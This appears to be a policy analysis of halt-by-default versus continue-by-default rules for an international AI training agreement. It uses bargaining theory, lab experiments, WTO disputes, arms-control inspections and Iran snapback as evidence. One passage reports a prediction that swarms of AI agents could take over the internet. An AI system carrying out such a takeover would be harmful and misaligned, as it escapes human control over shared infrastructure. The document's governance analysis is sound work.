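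They can also lengthen it by accident. Alesina and Drazen expected countries to delay longer if they had found ways to live with inflation, such as indexation, which raises wages and other payments in line with prices. Letting halted developers use their idle chips to serve existing customers would similarly help each side hold out. It would also reduce the losses from a false alarm, which favours halting when only the consequences of error count.

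A war of attrition may end on terms that were proposed earlier. Raymond Poincaré stabilised the French franc in 1926 with a programme much like his unsuccessful one of 1924, and Israel's successful 1985 programme included many parts that its government had previously rejected. A council might likewise take nine months to reach a settlement that it could have had on the first day.

Evidence beyond these cases broadly supports the model. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) studied a large sample of countries and found that governments were more likely to stabilise their finances during a crisis or just after taking office. Governments with large majorities and few constraints on the executive also acted more readily. A council of states has no equivalent of a large majority party, so it would take a crisis to make both sides settle. If the default is to continue training,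 that crisis might be the accident the agreement was supposed to prevent.

### Late state budgets

American state budgets offer a test of whether a harsh default makes people settle sooner. If a governor and legislature have not agreed on a budget when the fiscal year begins, some states must shut down much of the government, while others automatically continue funding it.

In *Late Budgets*, Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen (2012) used news reports and surveys of budget offices to find out when US states completed their budgets from 1988 to 2007. They found that 23% were late, and Good Authority's *Lessons from state governments about the government shutdown*, which draws on the same data, describes many of these as seriously late. The main causes were changes in the economy and divided government, in which no single party controls both the governorship and the legislature. Andersen and colleagues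 consider this pattern consistent with a war of attrition.

Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) argued that lawmakers settle sooner when missing the deadline hurts them politically or personally, even if they have to compromise on policy. They tested the idea on a different sample of state budgets, treating a late budget as a sign of gridlock, and the results supported it.

A researcher interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns* reported that divided government generally slows budgets down. But in states where missing the deadline shuts down the government, late budgets were no more likely under divided government than under one-party control. The researcher thought lawmakers in those states feared punishment at the next election.

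That is a large effect, since divided government is one of the two main causes of lateness. A recession can still delay the budget in a shutdown state. States also choose their own rules, and those that accept the risk of a shutdown may have more cooperative politics to begin with.

Congress is a less encouraging example, because lawmakers regularly miss the funding deadline even though the federal government also has to close many of its operations when money runs out. Woon and Anderson (2012), in *Political Bargaining and the Timing of Congressional Appropriations*, examined spending bills for fiscal years 1977 to 2009. They found that bills took less time when the key players were closer in ideology and when there were more benefits to distribute, and more time after an election. The fear of a shutdown was roughly constant over the period, so it cannot explain why some bills took much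 longer than others.

Louk and Gamage (2015) see lawmakers' frequent failure to agree on a budget as a reason to make the default milder. They recommend default budgets that keep the government running, based partly on those that some US states already have. Lawmakers would be under less pressure to agree, but the public would suffer less when they failed. The stopgap funding measures that Kiewiet and McCubbins discuss had much the same purpose, though Congress has to pass those each time.

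The Volcker Alliance's *Fuss Budgeting* mentions a harsher alternative, a package of tax increases and spending cuts so "obnoxious to both parties" that they would bargain seriously. Congress tried something similar in 2011, scheduling automatic cuts that neither party wanted, to take effect if a committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, and the cuts began in 2013.

Whatever its exact size, the effect in US states comes from a default that both sides dislike. A government shutdown embarrasses both the governor and the legislature, whereas halting one developer's run hurts one side and may please the other. The state evidence therefore supports halt-by-default only if the halt also covers the rivals' runs. But stopping everyone's training over one doubtful run would make each false alarm far more harmful, and would give every government with a frontier developer a reason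 to vote against opening a case.

### Trade disputes

World trade rules once let the losing country in a dispute stall the outcome, until drafters took that power away. From 1948 until the mid-1990s, the main rules came from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). When one member accused another of breaking them, a panel of experts wrote a report, which became binding only if all the members, including the losing country, adopted it by consensus. From the early 1980s, losing countries increasingly refused to agree, which left the reports without legal force.

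The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT's institutions in 1995, reversed the default. Members now adopt a panel report unless every one of them, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Since no member could block a bad report alone, the negotiators gave the parties a right of appeal to a permanent Appellate Body of seven members, three of whom hear each case. Appointments still needed consensus.

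The United States, which accuses the Appellate Body of exceeding its mandate, has used that consensus rule to block new appointments. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI), recounts that members' terms had been running out since June 2017. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, and the last term ended a year later. A panel report cannot become binding while an appeal against it is pending, so a losing country can appeal to a body with no members and leave the dispute unresolved. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the appointments for the hundredth time (McLoone 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

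Counts of these appeals differ. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) recorded appeals in 25 disputes pending at the end of 2022. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), a note for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, counted more than thirty by July 2026. In September 2026 the director of the WTO's legal affairs division put the number at 25, with four in the past year (*Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, Mail & Guardian, 2026). His figure may leave out appeals filed before December 2019.

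The tactic has also spread beyond the country that made it possible. Naidu attributes more than half of the appeals to developing countries, including India, Indonesia and China. In the dispute over Indonesia's restrictions on raw materials, the EU (2026) complained that Indonesia had repeatedly turned down offers of arbitration and had been "de facto blocking" a binding result.

The United States has itself appealed into the void. In January 2026 a panel ruled against its bonus tax credits for clean-energy projects that used American steel and components. The US had not disputed that the credits broke the rules, and its only defence was that they protected public morals. It appealed in February. Naidu argues that the quality of a defence becomes secondary when a government can keep a measure going by appealing into the void. By the same reasoning, a home state under continue-by-default would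 put little effort into its evidence.

Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, whom Naidu quotes, had another explanation for the weak defence. He thought that stronger arguments about natural resources or health were available, but that the Trump administration did not want to defend Joe Biden's climate policy. Both explanations may be right, since a government can choose a losing argument when losing does it so little harm.

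Many countries do not block WTO rulings by appealing "into the void", even when they could. In the two years to March 2026, members brought 22 new disputes, adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes (the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). One possible reason is that a country that blocks a ruling may later want another country to obey one.

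Some members also set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement in 2020, under which arbitrators hear appeals between them that the Appellate Body cannot. Cambodia's accession brought it to 62 members, which account for 60.4% of world trade (The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*). The arrangement has handled only two appeals, but it may deter others from being filed. The two arbitration awards that Pahis examined, one under the arrangement and one under a separate agreement between the EU and Turkey, each took no more than 90 days. The United States has not joined, so members in disputes with it lack this protection.

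The lack of a working appeals body also affects disputes in which nobody has appealed. In April 2023, a panel ruled for Taiwan against India's tariffs on technology products. According to Third World Network, the two sides had obtained eight postponements of the report's adoption before members put it off again, to 27 October 2026. Taiwan probably agreed to wait because India could have responded to a request for adoption by appealing to the empty body. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) describes a comparable decision that explicitly kept the rights to request adoption and to appeal, so members would adopt the report automatically unless one of the parties appealed first.

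The WTO's founders also left smaller opportunities for delay. A country can block the first request for a panel but cannot block the second by itself. In July 2026 the EU (2026) blocked Russia's request for a panel on its carbon border levy, and members set up the panel in September (TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026)). In November the United States used the same right against Brazil's complaint about American tariffs (McLoone (2026), in *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil*). This delay does limited harm because it ends on a known date without the staller's consent.

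Reversing the default kept WTO disputes moving for nearly 25 years, until the United States blocked Appellate Body appointments, which still needed every member's consent. An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Under MIRI's draft, a state that disliked the technical body's pause orders could block the choice of the next Director-General. Drafters could guard against a vacancy by letting the old Director-General stay in office until the Council chose a successor, or by having a deputy named in advance. A state that objected to the body's rulings as strongly as the United States objects to the Appellate Body's might then look for another step to block, or leave the agreement.

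## How does each default shift bargaining power between leading and lagging AI states?

The state that would suffer less from a deadlock over AI training can ask for more in the talks, and the default determines how much each state would suffer. Trade disputes drag on because of a similar imbalance, since a deadlock hurts the government that lost its case less than the one that won. In AI talks, the imbalance affects bargaining even if nobody stalls.

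### Dividing 100 points

Economists usually analyse such talks with John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution. It starts from each state's disagreement payoff, which is what that state receives if the two do not agree. In its simplest form, each state gets its disagreement payoff plus half of their joint gain from agreeing.

In a simple example, a leading state and a lagging state are negotiating over a doubtful training run, its inspections and perhaps some chip sales. An agreement is worth 100 points in total. Under continue-by-default, a deadlock leaves the leading state with 50 points and the lagging state with 10. Agreeing creates another 40 points, which they share equally, so the leading state ends up with 70 and the lagging state with 30.

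Under halt-by-default, a deadlock might leave the leading and lagging states with 20 points each. If an agreement adds 60 points and they split the gain equally, each ends up with 50. That is 20 fewer than the leader would get under continue-by-default, even though no halt takes place. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

The split depends only on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. The leader gets 50 plus half of that difference. A default that left the leader with 40 and the follower with nothing would be worse for both than the first default, but the split would still be 70/30. To help the follower, a default has to hurt the leader more than it hurts the follower.

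Fear of AI likewise leaves the split unchanged if both governments expect equal harm from a run that continues, because both disagreement payoffs fall by the same amount. If only the leader's government is worried, and it values the expected harm at 20 points, its disagreement payoff under continue-by-default falls from 50 to 30 and its share of the deal from 70 to 60. The more a government fears AI, the weaker its bargaining position when training continues by default, so it has a reason to sound calmer than it is. If a deadlock stops the run instead, it can admit its fear without weakening its position.

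### Whose training stops

The 50/50 result assumed a halt that hurt the leader much more than the follower. Other halts would not.

| What a deadlock does | Leader's disagreement payoff | Follower's disagreement payoff | Split of the 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues everywhere | 50 | 10 | 70 / 30 |
| All training stops in both countries | 45 | 5 | 70 / 30 |
| Only training beyond the leader's present level stops | 20 | 20 | 50 / 50 |
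| Only the leader's challenged run stops | 15 | 25 | 45 / 55 |
| Only the follower's challenged run stops | 50 | 0 | 75 / 25 |

Freezing both states in place delays them somewhat but preserves the lead, so the follower gains nothing in the talks. But over a long freeze, the lead may shrink if the halt covers training and not chip factories. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, gives an example in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Within a year of Washington tightening its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were supposed to prevent. A follower short of chips could use a freeze to make more.

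A training cap that applies only at the frontier stops the leader at once but lets the follower keep training until it catches up with the leader, though not overtake it.

A halt on a single challenged run has no such ceiling. It hurts only the run's owner, which the other side may overtake. Amir describes a similar case within one country. He writes that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company noted the vulnerability in question could already be reproduced in rival systems. The order concerned finished models, but a halt on one training run would have the same defect if competitors were close behind.

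A capability trigger that applies equally to every state will still stop the leader first, because the leader's runs reach the threshold first. The compute ban in MIRI's draft would work more like a freeze, because it covers frontier runs in both countries. Neither country could use the ban to catch up at the frontier, although a smaller country could.

### How far ahead is the United States?

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Finke (2026) assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, based on an estimate by Emberson (2026). The Associated Press was less definite in September, reporting that Chinese models were often cheaper to use than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*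 (2026).

Both descriptions may be right, since a model can match the best American system on some tests and trail it on others. A comparison of released models would also miss any that developers are holding back, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Seven months is a reasonable working figure, but the gap probably varies by capability, and it might be much smaller or larger when a halt trigger tied to cyberattacks is met.

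A cap at the frontier would eliminate a seven-month lead in about seven months if the follower kept training at its present pace. A 90-day halt would remove three months of that lead. If the difference between the disagreement payoffs shrank in proportion, from 40 points to about 23, the leader's share would fall from 70 to about 61. The leader could accept one such halt, but renewing it twice would eliminate the lead.

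The follower might catch up faster than that. In September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models such as Claude and GPT. The technique, called distillation, trains one model on the outputs of a better one. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies used distillation. A follower can distil only models that already exist, so distillation would help it reach the cap quickly during a halt but would be of little use in going beyond it.

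Chip controls also affect the follower's disagreement payoff. If lifting the controls raised that payoff from 10 points to 20 under continue-by-default, the follower's share of a deal would rise from 30 to 35. Washington could therefore offer chips in return for a default it prefers, or Beijing could demand chips as a condition of accepting a halt.

### What happened in the laboratory

Nash's solution describes two parties who must both agree. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) models bargaining in larger groups under different voting rules and tests the theory on students.

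Under unanimity, the result is the same as in the 100-point example. Each member can expect its disagreement payoff plus an equal share of the gain from agreeing, however likely the talks are to collapse after a failed proposal. Under any smaller majority, the member with the highest disagreement payoff never does best, because the others would have to offer it more for its vote and so form a coalition without it.

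In the experiment, 240 economics and business undergraduates in Bilbao bargained in groups of three over 100 tokens. In each round, the computer picked one player at random to propose a division, and all three voted. If the proposal failed, there was a one-in-three chance that the game ended and each player received a disagreement payoff known to everyone from the start. Otherwise there was another round. Half of the students needed all three votes to pass a proposal, and the other half needed two. Each student played 30 games, one of which counted for money, at 0.30 euros a token.

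The three players' disagreement payoffs were 20, 20 and 20 tokens in some games, 0, 20 and 40 in others, and 0, 0 and 60 in the rest. The gain from agreeing was always 40 tokens. The 0/20/40 games resemble a continue-by-default deadlock among a state without a frontier developer (0), a follower (20) and a leader (40). The 20/20/20 games resemble a halt that leaves all three states equal.

| Player's disagreement payoff | Unanimity: predicted | Unanimity: actual average | Majority: predicted | Majority: actual average |
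|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (with 20 and 40) | 13 | 12.5 | 43 | 32.5 |
| 20 (with 0 and 40) | 33 | 27.0 | 34 | 32.4 |
| 40 (with 0 and 20) | 53 | 44.2 | 24 | 30.4 |
| 0 (with 0 and 60) | 13 | 12.3 | 38 | 33.1 |
| 60 (with 0 and 0) | 73 | 58.7 | 25 | 28.5 |

A high disagreement payoff helped players a great deal under unanimity, but under majority rule it did not help and may have hurt them. When a proposer had to choose between two partners with different disagreement payoffs, 85% of the two-player coalitions included the one with the lower payoff. But the excluded player's loss was smaller than predicted, and it was statistically significant only for players with a disagreement payoff of 60.

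Those players averaged 28.5 tokens under majority rule, less than half of the 60 they would have received if the talks had collapsed. They could not leave the game, but a leading state could stay out of a council that could vote this way, and it would have little reason to join.

The students also responded less strongly to disagreement payoffs than the theory predicts. Under unanimity, players with a payoff of 60 should have received offers 60 tokens higher than players with nothing, but the difference was 32 tokens (51 against 19). In the 0/20/40 games, the difference was 22 tokens instead of 40. Miller and colleagues note that Anbarci and Feltovich found a similarly muted response when two players bargained against a deadline. If the effect on states were also about half the predicted size, the 70/30 split in the earlier example would be nearer 60/40.

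Fairness probably explains part of this. In the 0/0/60 games, when the player with 60 proposed, the theory predicted a division of 82, 9 and 9. The most common proposal was 70, 15 and 15, and it passed only 30% of the time. Players with a disagreement payoff of zero voted down offers even though being the only one to refuse lost them a substantial amount on average. A lagging state might likewise reject a lopsided offer, even if accepting would leave it better off than a deadlock.

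Unequal disagreement payoffs also made agreement harder under unanimity. First proposals passed 46% of the time when all three payoffs were equal, but 30% of the time in the 0/20/40 games and 38% in the 0/0/60 games. Under majority rule, 77% to 79% passed in every case. In the unequal games under unanimity, the three players earned between 83 and 84 tokens in total, which suggests that about four in ten of those games ended without agreement. A council that needs unanimity should expect more deadlocks when the default leaves one state far better off than another. This is a reason to prefer a halt that puts the states level over one that hurts a single state.

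Switching from continue-by-default to a halt that equalizes payoffs would correspond to moving from the 0/20/40 games to the 20/20/20 games. Miller and colleagues calculated from the rate at which proposals passed that each player in the equal games could expect about 30 tokens under unanimity. With the switch, the strongest player would lose about 15 tokens and the weakest would gain about 17. Under majority rule, the same calculation gives about 32 tokens each, close to the 30 to 33 that players earned in the unequal games. As in the five-member council, the choice of default redistributes power mainly when every member has a veto.

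These were students dividing small amounts of cash, and they knew one another's disagreement payoffs exactly. Governments would have to guess one another's payoffs, and under unanimity each would gain by appearing to have less to lose from deadlock than it does. Miller and colleagues expect players to act tough for this reason when disagreement payoffs are private. They also cite a model by Harstad in which voters tend to pick a representative attached to the status quo when a decision needs a large majority. By analogy, a leading state in a council with vetoes might send a delegate who dismisses the danger.

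### When one state can act alone

The calculations so far treat the default as the only alternative to a deal, but a powerful state can often ignore the council instead.

Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, modelled bargaining between states with vetoes when a superpower can act outside the institution, alone or with an ally. He found that this ability helps the superpower obtain agreements that others would otherwise veto, though usually not the agreement it likes best. If the others are unsure whether the superpower would really act, they may refuse, and it may then act alone although everyone would have preferred a deal. In other cases, their uncertainty leads them to authorise action that the superpower would not have begun without authorisation. Voeten used the model to explain the Security Council's decisions in the 1990s, including the failed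 attempt to agree on intervention in Kosovo.

The strictness scale from 0 to 10 shows how this might work for AI. Suppose a permissive state's ideal is 1, a cautious superpower's ideal is 9, each has a veto, and the default is 0. The permissive state would accept nothing above 2, which is as far from its ideal as the default is. Now suppose the superpower could impose a strictness of 7 by itself, for instance by cutting off chips, but doing so would hurt it as much as moving two steps further from its ideal. It would then prefer any agreement above 5 to acting alone, while the permissive state would prefer any agreement below 7 to being forced. They could settle on 6, which the permissive state would otherwise have vetoed. If the permissive state wrongly thought the superpower was bluffing, it would refuse and end up at 7.

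A leading state can also leave the agreement on its own and resume its training run, which limits how much halt-by-default can shift power. In the 100-point example, a halt left the leader with 20. If the leader would lose only 10 points in trade and reputation by leaving, it could leave and keep 40, and the follower, then free to train as well, would get 10. The leader would bargain as though the payoffs were 40 and 10, and the split would be 65/35, close to the result under continue-by-default. The halt would produce an even split only if the leader would lose 30 points or more by leaving.

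Finke thinks that reputation would be the main reason to comply unless states can switch off one another's AI infrastructure, and that the value of reputation depends on future trade between states with and without advanced AI. How much a halting default changes the bargaining therefore depends on what a state would lose by walking away, which the text of an agreement only partly influences. Technical controls that let each side block the other's chips would increase that loss much more than strict wording would.

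### States without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company that could trigger a finding, so they would lose little from a halt in the short term. A dangerous run, however, might harm them as much as anyone. They should usually prefer halt-by-default, unless they rely on buying access to the newest models or expect large benefits from those models soon.

The influence of states without a veto depends more on the voting rule than on the default. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) models bargaining in committees where only some members have a veto, and finds that members without one receive nothing from the committee's decisions in any equilibrium. It also examines two ways to reduce the power of veto holders, setting a deadline on negotiations and adding members without a veto, and calculates their effects for the UN Security Council. On this account, giving Brazil or Kenya a seat on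 a body where two other states hold vetoes would change little.

Such states do much better under majority voting. In the Bilbao experiment, the player with a disagreement payoff of zero earned 32.5 tokens in the 0/20/40 games under majority rule and 12.5 under unanimity. Proposers wanted its vote because it had little to lose. On a council like the fifteen-member one in the earlier version of MIRI's treaty, the United States and China might compete for the votes of states that have never trained a large model.

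Some of these states also have power outside the council. The Netherlands has no veto in any draft, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Amir thinks that middle powers such as Australia can do the most by drafting rules that the two rivals would never propose to each other. He recommends rules that each side would want to follow whatever the other did, such as human control over lethal force, and doubts that a pause could be such a rule.

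A state outside the agreement gains whenever a halt stops everyone inside it. If an outsider were 18 months behind the frontier and had enough chips to keep training, each 90-day halt would bring it three months closer, and six would bring it level. The leading and lagging states inside the agreement would both lose ground to it, so they share an interest in letting training continue or in making outsiders join. Halted developers might also try to move their training runs to states outside the agreement.

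Finke considers a non-signatory that obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends letting signatories withdraw on four months' notice, in time to stay ahead. Most treaties have a longer notice period, but four months may still be too long for a leader bound by a cap at the frontier. During the notice period, a follower training below the cap could close four months of the leader's seven-month lead.

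### What Washington and Beijing said about slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

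Neither government supported a slowdown. The next day, Trump played down calls for his administration to intervene, saying the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). In the remarks Xinhua quoted, he did not say whether China would slow its own work.

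An editorial in the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* pointed out that Amodei's proposal combined a slower pace with a preserved American lead. In the 100-point example, this is a freeze with chip controls holding down the follower's disagreement payoff, which is nearly the worst version of a halt for Beijing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety meant if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

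Beijing's reaction therefore does not show how it would respond to a cap that let Chinese developers catch up. Chinese officials acknowledge the danger in general terms. For example, the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

The positions had moved little by November. On the 19th, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that required great care. He opposed global regulation and "anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Xi's call the same day for AI to stay under human control was not a call to slow down. Bessent told CNBC that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In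 Military Situations* (2026)).

Public remarks are weak evidence of what either government would accept in private, because training now continues by default and a government that admitted to fear would weaken its bargaining position. But Trump committed himself more than Guo committed Beijing. He ruled out controls of any kind and added that his government "won't allow that to happen", which would make it harder for him to sign a halting agreement. If the agreement were a treaty, he would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

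### Would a leading state join?

A government deciding whether to join the agreement has to compare it with having no agreement. Without one, training continues and neither side gains from cooperation, so the leader has 50 points and the follower 10. We assume that one dispute in ten ends in deadlock even among members.

| Choice | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
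| No agreement | 50 | 10 |
| Join under continue-by-default | 68 | 28 |
| Join under halt-by-default | 47 | 47 |

Halt-by-default leaves the leader slightly worse off than no agreement, because a deal gives it only the 50 points it already had and it loses 30 in every deadlock. The follower would gain most from halt-by-default, but it still prefers continue-by-default to no agreement, so it cannot credibly threaten to refuse to join. On these numbers, the leader will insist on continue-by-default and get it.

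The calculation changes if, without an agreement, each state also expects the same harm from other countries' dangerous runs, and either a deal or a halt would prevent it. If that harm exceeds 3 points, the leader does better under halt-by-default than by staying out. That threshold is very low, so a government that takes the danger at all seriously should be willing to join if halt-by-default is the only agreement on offer.

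But it probably will not be the only one. Under continue-by-default, nine disputes in ten still end in a deal, so joining on those terms removes nine-tenths of the harm and also leaves the leader with more points. The leader should prefer halt-by-default only if it expects a harm of more than 210 points, over twice the total the two states are bargaining over. Someone who fears extinction would easily expect that much harm, but a government that mainly fears expensive cyberattacks would not.

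This weakens the claim that the leader's own exposure is enough reason for it to accept a halting default. That exposure is a good reason to want some agreement and few deadlocks.

The claim is stronger if American officials distrust Chinese safeguards more than their own. A Chinese training run would reach any given level of capability about seven months after an American one, and without an agreement no foreign inspector would be present. An American halt alone would not prevent this, but a rule that stopped both countries at the same threshold would. However, the United States can use its better models during those seven months to repair weaknesses in its own networks, which might work against cyberattacks but would help much less against an engineered virus.

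Finke's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that states would have to believe more strongly in the danger of AI before they would negotiate a limit. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. Governments later accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive, and Finke attributes this to how strongly they believed in the danger. He assumes that states willing to negotiate an AI limit would share a comparable belief. Nothing Washington or Beijing said between September and November suggests that they hold it yet.

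A leader might also join because it may not always be ahead. If the two states had a one-in-four chance of changing places before a deadlock, the leader's expected disagreement payoff under continue-by-default would fall from 50 to 40 and the follower's would rise from 10 to 20, making the split 60/40 instead of 70/30. At even odds, the default would not affect the split, and both states could choose it based only on the consequences of error. Governments that are unsure who will lead in five years would therefore find it easier to negotiate a default, but Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States was the world leader in superintelligence.

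## What happened in treaties that fixed the default in advance?

Governments have written default outcomes into treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons inspections, UN sanctions on Iran, commercial whaling and deep-sea mining, and some of those defaults have taken effect against states that opposed them. None of these treaties concerns AI, but they are a better guide than models with invented payoffs or experiments in which students divide tokens.

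### Inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member that suspects another of cheating request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. Under *Article IX*, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Members may vote to stop it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes, and the Council may not delay the inspectors while it deliberates.

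The Council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, neither can vote, so the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members support it, abstain or stay away.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours, and otherwise all preparations stop. According to an American article-by-article analysis of the treaty, states settled on this rule after a long argument. Some wanted a "red-light" process, in which an inspection would go ahead automatically unless the Council voted against it in time, while others wanted a "green-light" process, in which the Council would have to vote for it first, some of them by two-thirds.

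The default changes once the inspectors arrive. The treaty text, published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to enter into force, sets a separate rule for each later decision.

| Decision | Votes needed, out of 51 | If the votes are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | 30 in favour | No inspection |
| Stop it after the team's first report, due within 25 days | 26 in favour of stopping | It continues |
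| Drill for radioactive samples | 26 in favour | No drilling |
| Extend it beyond 60 days | 26 in favour | It ends |
| Keep it going when the team recommends ending it | 34 in favour of keeping it | It ends |

These decisions resemble the votes on starting, prolonging and lifting an AI halt, and the drafters set different defaults for them. An inspection is hard to start and, for its first two months, hard to interrupt, but making it longer or more intrusive requires a new vote. The inspectors can nearly always end their mission early, because overruling them takes two-thirds of the Council.

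The default also determines which side benefits from abstentions. Suppose 25 members want to inspect a powerful state, 14 are opposed and ten abstain. Under the test-ban treaty, the request fails by five votes. Under the chemical weapons rule, applied to a council of the same size, the opponents would need 39 votes to block the inspection and would have 14, so it would go ahead. Many governments would probably prefer not to vote against either Washington or Beijing, so an AI council should expect many abstentions.

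As far as anyone has reported, no state has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. By 2014 its inspectors had carried out more than 5,000 inspections of other kinds in 86 countries. Even when Western governments repeatedly accused Syria, a member since 2013, of chemical attacks, the convention's organisation investigated through a fact-finding mission rather than a challenge inspection.

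The procedure may put accusers off in several ways. An accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how it spies. The accused can shield sensitive installations that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and if the inspectors find nothing, it can claim to have been cleared. Afterwards the Council examines whether the accuser abused its right, and may consider making the accuser pay some of the costs. The accused may also respond with a request of its own. Perhaps the procedure also deters cheating, but the lack of requests doesn't show whether it does.

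The default in the Chemical Weapons Convention favored accusers, but it did not lead to many weak allegations. This record is only mildly reassuring for a halt-by-default agreement, because a challenge inspection does little harm to the accused state and doesn't help the accuser's industry, whereas a 90-day halt would leave a rival's chips idle.

The test-ban treaty's procedure has never been used, because the treaty is still not in force 30 years after states finished negotiating it. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. However, the treaty's monitoring stations, which do not need a vote to detect explosions, already operate and recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

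### Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could veto any new resolution. Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the deal, solved this by requiring a vote to continue the relief instead of a vote to restore the sanctions. According to UN News (2025), a participant could notify the Council of a significant breach, and the Council then had to hold this vote within 30 days. If the draft resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically. Diplomats call this procedure snapback.

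A Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Under snapback, the states that wanted to keep the sanctions relief needed nine votes for a resolution, and the United States, Britain and France could each veto it. Russia and China also had vetoes, but could not use them to keep the relief in place.

Delay helped Iran until France, Germany and Britain sent their notification in late August 2025, and helped the three European states afterward. Before the notification, Iran gained from delay because Resolution 2231 and the right to use snapback would expire on 18 October, after which Russia or China would have vetoed any attempt at sanctions.

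Iran did make a concession during the 30 days. On 9 September it signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, that covered all its nuclear facilities. The Europeans had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. France's representative said that Iran had still not met the "minimal demand" of disclosing where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium was. The bad default evidently made Iran more willing to bargain, but not enough to meet the Europeans' conditions. Iran may have feared the default less because it expected Russia and China to weaken the sanctions.

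On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) reports that this draft lost by the same four votes to nine, with the same two abstentions. Both drafts were five votes short, so the Western vetoes did not matter. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

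Russia, China and Iran did not accept the result. After the second vote, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Iran's foreign minister called any return of the sanctions "null and void". Iran's ambassador said his country recognised no obligation to implement it, in a United Nations recording from the first vote, *UN / Iran Snapback*.

Their legal argument was that the European states had lost the right to trigger snapback by breaking the deal themselves. Britain's representative replied that a participant only had to notify the Council of what it believed to be a significant breach. Resolution 2231 did not assign a court or neutral official to decide between these views.

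A similar dispute in 2020 had the opposite result. The United States, which had left the deal in 2018, announced it was triggering snapback, but most Council members held that it was no longer a participant. Washington declared the sanctions restored, but hardly any other state applied them. The procedure was the same in both years, but in 2025 nine members voted for the outcome it produced.

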